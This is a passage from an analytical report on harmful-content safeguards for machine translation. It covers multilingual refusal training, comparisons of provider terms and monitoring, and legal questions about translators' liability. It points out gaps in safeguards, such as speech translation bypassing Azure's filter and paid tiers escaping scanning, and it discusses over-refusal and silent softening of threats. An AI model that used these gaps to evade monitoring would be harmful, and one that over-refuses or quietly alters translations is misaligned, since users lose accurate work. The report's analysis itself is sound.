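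They built RefusEU, a collection of harmful requests in 12 European languages, each with a refusal and a harmful reply. They then used direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a model to prefer one reply to another. For a request x, a refusal r and a harmful reply h, the training reduces

L = −log σ(β × [log(π(r | x) / π₀(r | x)) − log(π(h | x) / π₀(h | x))])

Here π is the probability the model in training gives a reply, and π₀ is the probability it gave before training. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly training responds to changes in these probabilities. L falls as the refusal becomes more likely relative to the harmful reply than it was before training.

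Krasnodębska and colleagues started with two Llama 3.1 models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, that other developers had modified to stop refusing. Refusals after training would therefore come mostly from the new examples. The table gives the share of 16,800 harmful test requests that led to a harmful reply, averaged over the 12 languages.

| Training examples | Smaller model | Larger model |
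|---|---|---|
| None | 59.38% | 67.93% |
| English only | 2.52% | 5.12% |
| Six languages with abundant data | 3.20% | 2.89% |
| Eleven languages, without English | 2.13% | 2.01% |
| All 12 languages equally | 3.52% | 0.47% |

For the larger model, training in all 12 languages worked best by a wide margin and kept the rate below 1.5% in every language. For the smaller model, it was the worst of the four options, and leaving English out of the training worked best. The paper's text, however, describes training in all 12 languages as the best option for both models.

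Some of the larger model's improvement may come from having more training data rather than from the variety of languages. The English-only training used 2,889 examples, while the training in all 12 languages used 34,668. Separating the two effects would require training a model on 2,889 examples spread across the 12 languages.

The training barely affected general knowledge. On a multilingual exam, the larger model's average score fell from 72.97% to 72.73% after training in all 12 languages. English-only training had a more serious side effect, as the smaller model then replied much less often in the user's own language, with drops of nearly 40% for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which the researchers tested without further training, gave harmful replies to at most 2% of requests but nearly always refused in English, so someone who doesn't read English might not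 understand that it had refused.

On ordinary tasks in languages with less data, the smaller model's answers were more fluent and correct when another model translated the request into English and the answer back. Krasnodębska and colleagues measured only the quality of the language in this test, so it's unclear whether the two translations would leave warnings and refusals intact.

Language models wrote all the requests in RefusEU, and the test requests came from the same process as the training examples. Real users' requests may differ more from those examples, so the training might work less well in practice. The main results also include no test of over-refusal. Every training example rewards a refusal, so a model could learn to decline harmless requests, such as one for help understanding a threatening letter.

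## What translation companies' terms forbid and what they can see

Training a chat model to refuse has no effect on a dedicated translation engine. A company that sells such an engine can still forbid harmful uses in its contract and suspend customers it catches breaking the ban. But translation companies also promise their business customers not to store or read their text, and those that honor this promise learn little about what their customers translate.

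### What DeepL Pro forbids

DeepL Pro is the paid version of DeepL's translator. In clause 8.1.1 of its terms, DeepL forbids customers to use the service, or translations made with it, for illegal activities, spam, or any practice that Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act prohibits, such as social scoring. In the same clause, DeepL also forbids using them to run critical infrastructure, build a competing product or train another translation engine.

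It does not mention weapons instructions, hate speech, harassment or disinformation. The ban on illegal activities covers some of these cases, such as a gang translating messages to fraud victims or someone translating a bomb manual to prepare an attack. But it doesn't cover harmful acts that are legal, as publishing a false news story often is.

DeepL can use sanctions lists to exclude some propagandists without reading what they translate. It may end a contract at once if the customer is on a sanctions list of the European Union, the United Kingdom, the United States or the United Nations, and it doesn't offer the service in certain territories. The sanctions rule depends on the customer's identity, so a front company that is on no list can still sign up.

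DeepL lists harms in much more detail for its online forum, DeepL Bridges, than for translation. Its terms for free accounts forbid forum members to post hateful or threatening content, conspiracy theories, terrorist content and instructions that may harm other people. A customer who translates a bomb manual, which forum members may not post, breaks the translation terms only if translating it is illegal.

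One reason to treat forum posts and translations differently is that anyone can read a forum post, whereas a translation goes back to the person who supplied the text. A ban on translating hateful content would also apply to moderators who have to assess it and courts that have to try its authors. Rules about a customer's purpose avoid this problem, but a provider can seldom tell the purpose from the text, and DeepL has agreed not to look at paying customers' text to check this, or for almost any other reason.

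### What DeepL can see

Under clause 3.1.2, DeepL stores a paying customer's text only for as long as the translation technically requires, unless the customer asks to save it. Clause 3.1.4 lets DeepL access the text only to fix technical problems that could make the service unavailable. When certain errors occur, the system may keep an encrypted copy for up to 72 hours, which selected employees can decrypt with management's approval. DeepL doesn't link the copy to a customer, so an employee who found a bomb manual couldn't tell from the copy who had sent it.

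The permitted reasons for access don't include looking for misuse. Clause 7.4 also limits DeepL to using the text "solely in order to provide DeepL's Services to Customer". The terms don't describe a classifier that checks text for misuse in memory. DeepL could argue that such a check is part of the service, since the engine has to process every sentence anyway, but the wording doesn't clearly support this.

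DeepL keeps access logs for billing, security and statistics. These may record the time and size of each request but not the text. If a customer translated 1,700 news articles a day, roughly the daily output of the Pravda network's five newer sites in the summer of 2023, the logs would show about 2.6 million characters a day, assuming 1,500 characters per article. An online shop translating its product descriptions could produce the same pattern, so DeepL couldn't identify propaganda from the logs alone. Someone who translated a single weapons manual would leave no unusual pattern.

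The logs would be more useful after a tip from outside. If investigators sent DeepL a suspicious page and its Russian source, the company could translate the source again, compare the wording, and look for a request of matching size shortly before the page appeared. This might identify who did the translating for a campaign such as the Pravda network, but only if the investigators had guessed the right company.

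Users of DeepL's free services get less confidentiality. Clause 3.3.2 lets DeepL permanently keep text sent through its free API. The terms for free accounts also let DeepL train its neural networks on what people translate. DeepL could search this text for misuse, though neither set of terms commits it to doing so. People who want to hide what they translate can avoid this risk by paying for DeepL Pro, but they then have to provide a billing address and payment method, which might help to identify them.

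If DeepL learns that a paying customer has broken the rules, it can suspend access after written notice. It must restore access within a reasonable time if the customer gives a binding statement that the breach won't happen again. DeepL can also end the contract over a material breach, but the customer has 30 days to fix the breach if it can be fixed.

DeepL can suspend a customer immediately and indefinitely for acting with fraudulent intent. All five examples in that clause concern people who cheat DeepL itself, for instance with a stolen credit card. The examples aren't exhaustive, so the clause might also cover a gang that pays its bills but defrauds other people.

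### Could the ban on benchmarking stop safety tests?

Clause 8.1.1 also forbids customers "to perform benchmark or other capacity testing of DeepL's technical infrastructure". This matters to anyone who wants to use a dedicated translation engine to repeat Chu and colleagues' experiment, by sending DeepL 1,357 harmful texts and checking the translations.

The words "other capacity testing" imply that a benchmark here means a test of capacity, such as how many requests the servers can handle per second. If so, researchers are allowed to test how DeepL translates threats. But clause 3.2.2 describes the API as access to "technical infrastructure based on machine learning", which suggests that the infrastructure includes the translation engine. In machine learning, a benchmark usually measures the quality of a model's output, so the ban could also cover safety tests.

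The narrower reading fits the sentence better, but a researcher who relies on it takes a risk. DeepL normally limits each side's liability to twelve months' charges, but this limit doesn't protect a customer who breaks clause 8.1.1. Researchers can ask DeepL for written permission, but that would let the company choose who tests it. DeepL could remove the doubt by adding a sentence that exempts safety research.

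Google's terms are clearer, but they forbid some tests and allow others. In its Acceptable Use Policy, Google forbids customers to test its cloud services to find limitations or evade filters, unless their agreement allows it. In its Service Specific Terms, Google lets customers run benchmark tests themselves and publish the results. Measuring how often Cloud Translation softens threats would probably count as a benchmark test, but looking for ways around a filter probably wouldn't.

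Google's customers may publish test results if they let Google test their own public products in return and disclose everything another person would need to replicate the test. The disclosure requirement suits a test of news articles. But a responsible researcher who tested translations of working weapons instructions would not want to publish the instructions, and so might be unable to publish the results without Google's consent.

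### Google's policies for translation and generative AI

Google's Acceptable Use Policy, which covers its translation API, Cloud Translation, is more specific than DeepL's list. It forbids customers to use Google's cloud services to promote terrorism, serious violence or child sexual exploitation, or for defamation, fraud, phishing and spam. It also bans distributing "hoaxes", but the word appears in a list with viruses and corrupted files, so it may refer to computer hoaxes such as fake virus warnings. It is doubtful whether this ban would cover a false story about the Ukrainian president.

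Google's rules that apply to all its services don't mention hate speech. Another section forbids customers to disparage, discriminate against or harass people, or to assist in the unlawful use of weapons, but it applies only to Google Maps Platform, so developers don't agree to it when they use Google's translator.

Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy*, last changed in December 2024, names many more harms, including hate speech, harassment, self-harm, violent extremism, and deliberately misleading claims about elections or health. It applies only to products that refer to it. When cloud customers use what Google calls a Generative AI Service, the Service Specific Terms add this policy to the Acceptable Use Policy.

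Most of the Acceptable Use Policy concerns the customer's purpose. The NVIDIA team that translated unsafe training examples with Google's service did not obviously break it, because making a model safer is neither illegal nor fraudulent. By contrast, the Prohibited Use Policy bans "generating or distributing content" that facilitates various harms, which could include a faithful translation of a recruitment leaflet. Google may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, so a journalist could ask for one but might not get it.

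Cloud Translation offers a dedicated engine and a Gemini-based model, which may fall under different policies. The longer policy applies to the Gemini model only if Google classes it as a Generative AI Service, a term Google defines through a separate list of products. If so, a developer who switches from the dedicated engine to Gemini by changing one setting accepts a longer list of prohibited uses for the same text.

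People who use the Google Translate app have a different contract. According to Google's *List of services & service-specific additional terms*, consumer services come under Google's general Terms of Service, while most of its developer products have their own terms. The Prohibited Use Policy would apply to the app's Gemini mode only if Google refers the app's users to it.

Where that policy applies, Google uses automated systems and human reviewers to look for misuse and notifies users when it confirms a violation. It may restrict a person's whole Google account after repeated violations, so a mistaken decision could limit their use of other Google services as well as the translator. Users can appeal.

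### What Google stores

In its data FAQ for Cloud Translation, updated in August 2026, Google promises to hold text "briefly in-memory" while translating it and to use it only to provide the service. The FAQ doesn't mention any check for misuse. The promise covers the whole API, without distinguishing the dedicated engine from the Gemini option.

Google watches its Generative AI Services much more closely. Classifiers look for signs of abuse, and if they flag something for investigation, Google may store the customer's prompts for up to 90 days. Employees may read the flagged prompts and contact the customer. If the customer doesn't respond adequately, or if the abuse is severe, Google can suspend or end the customer's access to its cloud services.

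If the Gemini translation option is a Generative AI Service, these rules seem to conflict with the FAQ's promise to translation customers that Google holds text only briefly, because a flagged text could stay on file for 90 days. Google could resolve this by describing the Gemini option separately in the FAQ.

By default, Google's prompt logging for this monitoring excludes customers with a Google Cloud Master Agreement, a separate contract from Google's standard online terms. If large companies are more likely to have such agreements, the heaviest users of Google's models may be the least likely to have their prompts stored.

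Google has extended its monitoring over the past two years. It added a section on generative AI abuse to its cloud terms in October 2024, according to its change log. In May 2025, it kept flagged prompts for up to 30 days, compared with 90 now, and any customer could apply for an exemption.

The rules are strictest for what Google calls "Advanced AI", which includes several of the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Google's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum*, dated 30 July 2026, allows Google to keep customers' prompts and the models' answers for up to 30 days and have people review them if necessary. According to its monitoring page, Google logs every prompt and answer, whether or not a classifier has flagged it, though some model providers grant exemptions.

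How long Google keeps a Google Cloud customer's text therefore depends on which tool translates it. Cloud Translation holds the text briefly in memory, but if the customer uses OpenAI's GPT Astra through Google's platform, Google normally keeps both the original and the translation for up to a month. The translation may carry the same risk of harm either way, but a model such as Astra can do many dangerous things that a translation engine can't, which gives Google a reason to monitor it more closely.

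### Microsoft's filter and the profanity settings

Microsoft also treats translation and generative AI differently. Pairaphrase's *Data Handling & Governance*, a summary from a company that sells translation software, indicates that Microsoft doesn't store text sent for translation and deletes documents after processing them. If so, Microsoft would have no text to examine after a complaint about a customer's translations.

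Microsoft applies a content filter by default to OpenAI's models in its Azure cloud. The filter scores text as safe, low, medium or high in four categories: hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Customers can adjust the filter for certain models. Microsoft separately monitors use for signs that a customer is breaking its terms.

Microsoft's translation API can use an OpenAI model in place of the dedicated engine. If the filter applies to these requests as it does to others, a customer who switches to the language model will no longer get translations of some texts. These could include historical texts, because Microsoft rates historical references to genocide as medium violence even when the writer doesn't endorse the genocide. It gives the same rating to instructions for attacking a person, so a customer who blocks everything rated medium or higher would get no translation of either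 the instructions or a museum's text about the Holocaust.

Microsoft trained and tested the filter in eight languages: English, German, Japanese, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese and Chinese. The filter checks both the prompt and the answer. In a translation from Tamil into English, only the answer is in one of these languages, and in a translation from Tamil into Ukrainian, neither is. Checking both texts also gives the filter two chances to block a harmless translation by mistake. If it wrongly blocked 2% of harmless texts on each side, independently, it would block 1 − 0.98² ≈ 4% of harmless translations.

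The filter doesn't apply to Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, which can also translate foreign speech into English text. A threat in a voice message could therefore pass through Whisper on Azure, even though the filter might block the same threat if it were sent in writing to a chat model.

The profanity settings in Microsoft's translator and Amazon Translate have a different purpose from a harm filter. The customer decides whether to turn them on, so someone translating abuse to send it can leave them off. Amazon Translate's tendency to choose clean words might make such abuse milder, but it could also mislead a victim who wants to know what a message means.

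A profanity mask would miss the threat in the Spanish message about the bicycle. Azure's filter could detect it, because its violence category covers language about damaging objects as well as hurting people. The filter might then block the whole message, and the recipient would get no translation.

### OpenAI's checks

OpenAI monitors its services more openly than any of the translation companies. Its *Transparency & content moderation*, updated in May 2026, lists classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares the digital fingerprint of content with those of known material. OpenAI also acts on user reports, and its staff may review flagged content. Penalties range from warnings to account closure, and users can appeal.

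OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* describes an extra automated check on some requests in ChatGPT and the API. If the check finds that the product can't provide the response safely, the user may receive nothing. The check operates outside the model that does the translating, so it can stop a translation that OpenAI's rule on user-supplied text would allow. A manual for a biological weapon would be an obvious candidate for blocking, and the check could reduce the danger from the unclear wording of OpenAI's translation rule.

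The advice for users whose requests fail the check doesn't help translators much. OpenAI suggests that people doing biological work narrow the request and leave out unnecessary procedural details. A weapons inspector who needs to know exactly what a foreign document contains can't do that. The inspector could report the block as a mistake, but OpenAI asks for a redacted description of the task and doesn't promise to lift the block.

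OpenAI's monitoring also has exceptions for confidentiality. According to Pairaphrase, OpenAI keeps text sent through its API for up to 30 days to identify abuse, but some customers qualify for "Zero Data Retention". OpenAI may still be able to check those customers' text as it passes through, but would have much less to examine afterwards.

### The terms side by side

The table compares the companies' terms and guides. "None described" means that the documents mention no such measure, but the company may still have one.

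| | DeepL Pro | Google Cloud Translation, dedicated engine | Google's Generative AI Services | OpenAI models on Azure | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harms named | Illegal activity, spam, practices banned by Article 5 of the AI Act | Terrorism, serious violence, child abuse, fraud, spam | The same, plus hate speech, harassment, self-harm and deceptive claims about elections or health | Hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, as filter categories | Extra checks for biology and cybersecurity; other harms in its usage policies |
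| Filter for harmful text | None described | None described | Available for certain services | On by default | Classifiers, blocklists and hash-matching |
| Text kept to investigate misuse | None | None described | Flagged prompts, up to 90 days | Not specified in the filter guide | API text, up to 30 days, with exceptions |
| Human review for misuse | None described | None described | Flagged prompts, with some customers exempt | Not specified in the filter guide | Yes |
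| Penalties | Suspension or termination | Suspension or termination | Suspension or termination | Not specified in the filter guide | Warning, restriction or termination |
| Public reports of misuse | No commitment | No commitment | No commitment | No commitment | Publishes selected cases |

The dedicated translation services list the fewest harms in their terms and do the least monitoring. OpenAI could write detailed reports on the campaigns in Argentina and Cambodia because it could read requests and connect them with accounts. DeepL could not write a similar report about a paying customer without changing how it handles text. Google is in much the same position because of its promises for Cloud Translation.

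None of the documents includes figures on suspensions for harmful translations or on successful appeals, so outsiders can't tell whether a company enforces its rules.

### Confidentiality and the search for misuse

Professional translators handle contracts, medical records and court files for clients who expect confidentiality. The American Translators Association has published advice that translators should use machine translation through an API, quoting Google's promise to use the text only to provide the service. A company that began to store and read such text would lose some of these customers, who would have a fair complaint.

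Even an accurate classifier would expose many innocent people's texts to reviewers. Suppose a provider screens 100 million texts a day, of which 100 contain dangerous instructions. A classifier that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest would flag 90 dangerous texts and about 100,000 harmless ones. Reviewers would have to read about 1,100 harmless texts for every dangerous one.

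A classifier that looks for violence is most likely to wrongly flag witness statements, medical reports and asylum claims, because they describe real violence. Human reviewers would then see some of the most private documents that people translate.

Translation companies also learn less from monitoring when the customer is a software company. Google forbids customers from reselling Cloud Translation but lets them build it into their own apps. Google then knows who the app's developer is but may know nothing about the person who typed the text. If Google suspended the developer over one user's fraud, every other user of the app would lose the translator too. The developer is better placed to find the person responsible, and Google's Acceptable Use Policy already forbids customers from letting their users break the rules.

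Google has tried a partial compromise with a version of its Gemini 4 Argon model that places fewer restrictions on cybersecurity work. It may keep logs of prompts and answers for up to 30 days, but it keeps them inside the customer's own cloud environment. Software turns the logs into short overlapping pieces of text, called "anonymized shingles", and analyses patterns of use. Customers with a master agreement are exempt from human review by default.

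A translation company could adapt this method to a much narrower purpose. It could compare pieces of each text in memory with pieces of known weapons manuals, keep only the matches and discard everything else immediately. This would miss new or reworded manuals and flag some historians and inspectors. But very few ordinary contracts or medical records would match, so reviewers would read far less private text than with a general classifier.

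Such a scan makes more sense for weapons manuals than for hate speech or propaganda. Few people need to translate a working manual, and the harm from one misuse could be very large. Millions of people have reason to translate hateful messages or false news stories, and a company can't learn their reasons by matching text. For propaganda, the volume and timing of requests in the access logs are a better starting point and reveal less about other customers.

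A company that introduced any such scan would have to tell its customers. DeepL and Google both promise to use paying customers' text only to provide the service, and a secret scan for misuse would be hard to reconcile with that promise, even if it stored almost no data.

### Models that no provider monitors

None of these measures affects people who run a downloaded model on their own computers, as the operators of the CopyCop sites apparently did. The developers of models such as NLLB-200 and TranslateGemma can forbid harmful uses in a licence, but they cannot see who breaks it.

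Stricter monitoring could push more people towards models they can run themselves, but many wouldn't switch. The fraudsters who posed as American law firms used ChatGPT to translate their messages even though they could have downloaded a free engine. Running a good model takes some technical skill and suitable hardware, which a web page doesn't require. Monitoring can therefore catch people who value convenience or don't expect anyone to check what they translate.

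Downloadable models also let law firms, hospitals and human rights groups translate confidential documents without trusting a provider's promises. The Swiss Federal Supreme Court already runs language models on its own computers for this kind of work. If translation companies start scanning paying customers' text, organisations with similar needs will have a stronger reason to do the same.

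## What the law and professional codes ask of translators and providers

A translation company can close the account of a customer who breaks its terms, and a court can send a translator to prison. Chu and colleagues cited the prosecution of an American, Tarek Mehanna, and a translators' code of ethics to argue that chat models should refuse to translate harmful text, but both sources support a narrower claim.

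### What the appeal court decided about Mehanna's translations

In February 2004 Mehanna, then 21, flew from Boston to the Middle East and spent a week in Yemen. Prosecutors said he was looking for a terrorist training camp, but he said he had gone to study. In 2005 he began translating Arabic material into English for at-Tibyan, a website for people sympathetic to al-Qaeda. At least some of the material came from al-Qaeda or supported it. After a 37-day trial, a jury convicted him of four terrorism offences and three involving false statements. The judge sentenced him to 17 and a half years in prison.

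Prosecutors offered the trip and the translations as alternative grounds for three of the terrorism charges. The fourth, conspiracy to kill people abroad, rested only on the trip. The jury found Mehanna guilty on every charge without saying which ground it accepted, so the verdict doesn't show whether it considered the translations criminal.

On appeal, Mehanna argued that the verdict might punish speech protected by the First Amendment. The First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, upheld all his convictions in *United States v. Mehanna* (2013). It applied a Supreme Court rule for verdicts with alternative grounds. An appeals court may have to reverse if the trial judge misstated the law in a way that allowed the jury to convict someone for legal conduct. But if the judge stated the law correctly and one ground merely lacks evidence, the conviction stands as long as the evidence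 proves the other.

The appeal judges found no mistake in the jury instructions and ample evidence about Mehanna's trip to Yemen. They therefore had "no occasion to examine the factual sufficiency" of the translations. They approved a legal test for when translation is a crime but did not decide whether his translations met it.

American law forbids giving "material support" to a foreign terrorist organisation, and support can include services such as translation. Under the test from *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, a 2010 Supreme Court decision, the First Amendment doesn't protect a translator who works in coordination with the organisation or at its direction. Someone who translates its propaganda entirely independently doesn't break this law, even if they want to advance its aims.

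Mehanna's lawyers wanted the judge to tell the jury that a translator must have a direct connection to the group. The appeals court held that the law does not require one, so a request passed on by a go-between could be enough.

This part of the ruling is more than a passing remark because, as a commentary in Lawfare points out, the court couldn't uphold the convictions without also approving the instructions on translation. The First Circuit's later decision in *United States v. Wright* (2019) shows how much such instructions matter. The court overturned a conviction for conspiring to support the Islamic State because the trial judge had defined "coordination" wrongly.

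Sources disagree on whether Mehanna coordinated with al-Qaeda. *Applying the Holder Standard*, a law journal article, describes a message in which an associate passed on a translation request from "the cloud people", whom a government expert identified as al-Qaeda's propaganda arm. The evidence did not show that Mehanna fulfilled this request, but he did translate another text, *39 Ways to Serve and Participate*. The Center for Constitutional Rights' *United States v. Mehanna* argues that the case rested on a religious text and the subtitles of a publicly available video, and that no terrorist organisation had requested or received either translation.

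Pochon (2013), writing before the appeal ruling, argued that the conviction did not gravely endanger free speech because the Supreme Court had already separated independent advocacy from coordinated work. That distinction is clear enough in principle, but it protects a translator less well if a jury can convict without stating whether the translations were independent or coordinated, and an appeal court then has no need to check.

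The verdict against Mehanna doesn't establish that he was convicted for translating terrorist books and videos, although Chu and colleagues describe him as convicted of providing material support "including translating" them. The government itself argued on appeal that the jury had probably relied on his trip to Yemen, because nothing else could support the conspiracy to kill charge. The case is good evidence that prosecutors can treat translation as a crime if the translator coordinates with a terrorist group, but not that translating extremist material is illegal in itself.

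### Why an automatic service lacks the required knowledge

Mehanna's prosecutors used two laws on material support. A person breaks the first only if they know that the organisation they help is a designated terrorist organisation or engages in terrorism, but they need not intend to further its attacks. A person breaks the second only if they know or intend that their support will help to prepare or carry out particular violent crimes.

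A translation engine has no knowledge in the legal sense, so a prosecutor would have to show what the company's staff knew. If nobody reads the text, as DeepL promises its paying customers, the staff normally know nothing about it. Even staff who read it might not learn whether the user is working with the group, which is the fact that matters, because that usually isn't in the text.

Using translation software does not give the user this protection. Someone who agrees to supply al-Qaeda with English versions of its leaflets provides the same service whether they translate the leaflets themselves or use machine translation.

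A company could still acquire the necessary knowledge, for example if the police told it that a customer was an al-Qaeda front. If it kept selling translations to that customer, it might be supplying a service to a group it knows to be terrorist, under the law on designated organisations. On this reading, it wouldn't matter if the texts were only hotel bookings, because the law covers services in general and not just harmful content. American courts can also treat deliberately avoiding an obvious truth as knowledge. An ordinary promise of confidentiality falls far short of that, but ignoring a specific warning might come close.

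Checking customers against sanctions lists, as DeepL's terms allow, is therefore a more relevant precaution against this crime than filtering for violent words.

### What translators' codes require

Chu and colleagues cite the code of the International Association of Professional Translators and Interpreters (IAPTI). They write that it requires translators to refuse material that could harm the public interest, the law or the profession, and they give weapons production as an example.

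IAPTI's *Code of Ethics* doesn't mention weapons, harmful texts or a duty to refuse them. The closest clause bars members from taking part in anything that might encourage actions "detrimental to the public interest", to the law or to the profession. The clause concerns what the work might lead to, and a text's content is only part of the evidence for that. Translating a bomb manual for a client planning an attack would surely break this rule, while translating it for a prosecutor would serve the public interest.

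A general duty to refuse has even less support in two other codes, the American Translators Association's *ATA Code of Ethics and Professional Responsibility* (2023) and the 2012 code of the Australian Institute of Interpreters and Translators (AUSIT), which New Zealand's national association also adopted.

| | IAPTI | American Translators Association | AUSIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing work | Avoid practices that might favour harmful or illegal actions; accept only jobs done to a proper standard | Work within one's qualifications; no clause on harmful texts | Decline work if personal beliefs make impartiality difficult |
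| Accuracy | Work "thoroughly and responsibly" | Convey meaning accurately, appropriately and without bias, depending on context | Do not soften, strengthen, add or omit |
| Confidentiality | Required, except when disclosure is unavoidable | Required | Required, unless the client agrees to disclosure or the law demands it |

AUSIT's code comes closest to contradicting Chu and colleagues' claim. It makes translators responsible for the accuracy of the translation, not for what their clients write. Under the code, a translator who finds a racist leaflet too upsetting to translate impartially should turn the job down. But the purpose is to keep the translator's feelings from affecting the translation, and another translator could accept the job without breaking the code.

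*Moral ambiguity* (McDonough Dolmaya, 2011) compared 17 professional codes, 16 from associations in 15 countries and one from the International Federation of Translators. All 17 required confidentiality and competence, and 12 addressed accuracy. Only five prohibited members from accepting work intended for illegal, immoral or similar purposes.

Even those five codes left translators much discretion. The Irish, British and South African codes applied when translators believed that a client had an illegal or dishonest purpose. Guatemala's applied only when translators were certain of it, and expressly excused them from asking. The Irish and British codes also required members to report such requests to the authorities or the association.

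Associations have revised some of these codes since 2011, so the count describes the profession as it was then. A missing clause doesn't permit crime. *Using the Code of Professional Conduct*, from Britain's Institute of Translation and Interpreting, explains that the institute's code doesn't try to repeat legal duties because members must obey the law anyway.

Some professional codes require translators to refuse work when they know or believe that the client will use it to do harm, but the codes don't require them to refuse material just because it is harmful. Similarly, OpenAI's rule is that a model should translate text the user supplies but refuse if the user reveals an illicit purpose.

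The codes support faithful translation more strongly. A human translator who quietly weakened a threat, or added a sentence condemning the Kremlin to a Kremlin statement, would break AUSIT's rules on accuracy and on keeping opinions out of the work. McDonough Dolmaya quotes a British rule that members must not knowingly mistranslate "even if instructed to do so". A translator with a moral objection can decline openly, but may not present an altered text as the original.

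Human translators keep a client's secrets, but they have read the text and usually know who the client is, so they can form a belief about what the text is for. At a company that promises not to read customers' text, nobody can do this. To follow the profession's rule on refusal, the company would have to either read private documents or leave the decision to a program that seldom has information about the text's purpose.

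### Is a translator an intermediary under the Digital Services Act?

Professional codes bind only association members. A company that provides translation software needs to know whether it could be legally responsible for a harmful translation that none of its staff has seen.

The European Union's Digital Services Act protects certain online services from liability for illegal content supplied by their users. A "mere conduit", such as an internet provider that carries data through a network, is protected only if it doesn't start the transmission, choose who receives it, or select or modify the information. The Act also protects hosts, which store information at a user's request, as long as they act quickly once they know it is illegal.

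These conditions are settled law, but how they apply to translation is debatable because a translation service doesn't fit either category well. When someone pastes in a leaflet, the company returns the translation to that person and sends it to nobody else. The text travels over a network, but the customer is paying for the rewriting. A stand-alone translation service is therefore probably not a conduit.

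A messaging app that translates between two users looks more like a "mere conduit" under the EU's Digital Services Act, since it carries a message from one person to another. To qualify, it would have to show that translating the message doesn't modify it. The Act's recitals allow technical changes that leave the integrity of the information intact, which would cover compressing a file. Translation replaces the words, so it would most naturally count as modifying the message.

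The app's lawyers could reply that the meaning is the information, and that a faithful translation preserves it. This argument is reasonable when the translation is faithful, but it would fail for a mistake like the one Facebook's software made when it translated "good morning" as "attack them".

The protection for hosts may cover translations that a customer saves. It fits poorly with text that a service holds in memory for a few seconds, because the user has asked for a translation, not storage. A social network clearly hosts its users' original posts, but it is less clear whether the protection covers translations that its own software generates and displays beside them.

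Losing this protection doesn't make a company liable. A person harmed by a translation would still need another law, such as a national defamation law, that makes the translation unlawful and the company responsible for it. If nobody had warned the company, it could often argue that it didn't know what the text said.

### Whose words are they under Section 230?

American law protects online services more broadly. Brannon and Holmes explain in *Section 230*, a report for Congress, that a court may not treat a service as the publisher or speaker of information someone else provided. This rule does not require the service to leave the information unmodified.

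In U.S. law, *Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act* (1996) includes in its definitions providers of tools that "translate content", as well as tools that forward, search or organise it. Such a provider can count as a protected service if it gives many users access to a server. An online translator does this, but a model that someone runs on their own computer does not. Congress may have meant conversion between computer formats when it wrote "translate", though the ordinary meaning of the word includes human languages.

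A service that qualifies for protection is immune only for information that comes from someone else. The law treats anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information as a provider of it. According to a Congressional Research Service brief, services have no immunity for content they developed themselves.

The user supplies the meaning of a translation, and the software produces the words. If the Spanish message about the bicycle becomes "Clear off, idiot, or I'll smash your bike", the insult and the threat come from whoever wrote the Spanish. The company can argue that it only passed on someone else's information in another language. It can also cite *Zeran v. America Online*, an influential ruling that lists altering content among the publisher's functions that the law protects. The other side can point out that the software produced every English word. For a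 faithful translation, the company seems to have the better argument, because it added nothing harmful.

A translation company's Section 230 argument is much weaker if its engine writes "you filthy idiot" when the user never wrote "filthy", because the company is then at least partly responsible for creating the insult. If the Palestinian worker had sued Facebook in an American court over "attack them", Facebook would have had difficulty attributing those words to him. He would still have needed a valid claim, such as defamation, because Section 230 doesn't supply one.

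Chat models make the boundary harder to draw because they can translate, explain and rewrite in a single answer. A model that translates a scammer's message and also makes it sound more like a lawyer wrote it has done more than translate. Each such addition weakens the company's claim that all the information came from the user.

Section 230 also protects services that restrict access to objectionable material in good faith. An open refusal to translate a threat would probably qualify. Silently softening the threat is less clearly protected, because the reader still receives a text and may rely on it. A company that wants legal protection for its safety measures therefore has some reason to refuse openly.

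None of this would help in a criminal case like Mehanna's, because Section 230 has no effect on criminal law, according to the U.S. Code. A translation company accused of supporting terrorists would have to argue instead that it lacked knowledge.

### The EU's rules on labelling AI output

The Digital Services Act and Section 230 cover responsibility for content, while Article 50 of the EU's AI Act covers openness about the use of AI. Article 50 does not require anyone to refuse or filter harmful text. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (20 July 2026) discuss translation under three of the article's rules.

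| Rule | Who must comply | Treatment of translation in the guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Article 50(1): tell people they are interacting with AI | The system's provider | Doesn't apply to automated translation tools, but does apply to chatbots |
| Article 50(2): mark AI output so that software can detect it | The system's provider | Exempts AI-generated translations of text |
| Article 50(4): label AI text published to inform the public on matters of public interest | The person or organisation using the AI | Exempts a translation if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility |

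Article 50(2) contains an exception for systems that don't substantially alter the input or its meaning. The Commission's guidelines list translation as an example, along with spellchecking and grammar correction. But the guidelines are non-binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act, so providers can't be completely certain that the exception covers translation.

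The Commission's test also leaves room for argument about unfaithful translations. Under the test, a change is substantial if it significantly affects meaning, style or intent, assessed case by case. A translation that turns "we will strike again" into "we may respond" changes all three, so someone could argue that the exception doesn't cover it. A provider would answer that the Commission lists translations without requiring them to be good, and that a marking rule can't sensibly depend on mistakes the provider hasn't noticed.

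Deliberate rewriting is easier to classify because the guidelines require marks on summaries and on rewritten text whose style, structure and meaning have changed. Text produced by the CopyCop instruction to "Rewrite in French" while condemning President Macron would therefore need a mark. The translation exception covers translations "of text", while the Commission requires marks on realistic speech in a specific person's voice. A speech translator that imitates the speaker may therefore need to mark its audio, even though a written translation of the same words needs no mark.

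Under the Digital Services Act, a conduit loses its protection if it modifies information at all, apart from technical adjustments. The AI Act's exception doesn't help a provider here, even though the Commission doesn't consider translation a substantial change, because the word "substantially" appears only in the AI Act.

Products that combine translation with conversation raise a similar problem under Article 50(1). The rule doesn't cover an ordinary translation box, but it does cover ChatGPT as a chatbot, even when someone uses it only to translate. Google Translate's "ask" button for follow-up questions could bring that part of the app under the rule too, although Google wouldn't need to tell users they were dealing with AI if that would be obvious to them.

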